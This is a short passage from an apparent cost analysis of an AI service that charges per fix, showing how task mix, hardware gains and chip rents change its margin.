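The hardware gains are the same throughout, but the mean ranges from 25 cents to $2.19, and the change in mix more than doubles it in every row. The company would also have to allow for chip rents. If computing is the only cost, a shortage that made rents 40% higher than expected would raise every figure in the table by 40%.

Under the central estimate, the company could charge $1 per fix and earn 50 cents on each. If very long tasks became three times as common, it would lose 9 cents on each, even though every type of task had become at least five times cheaper.
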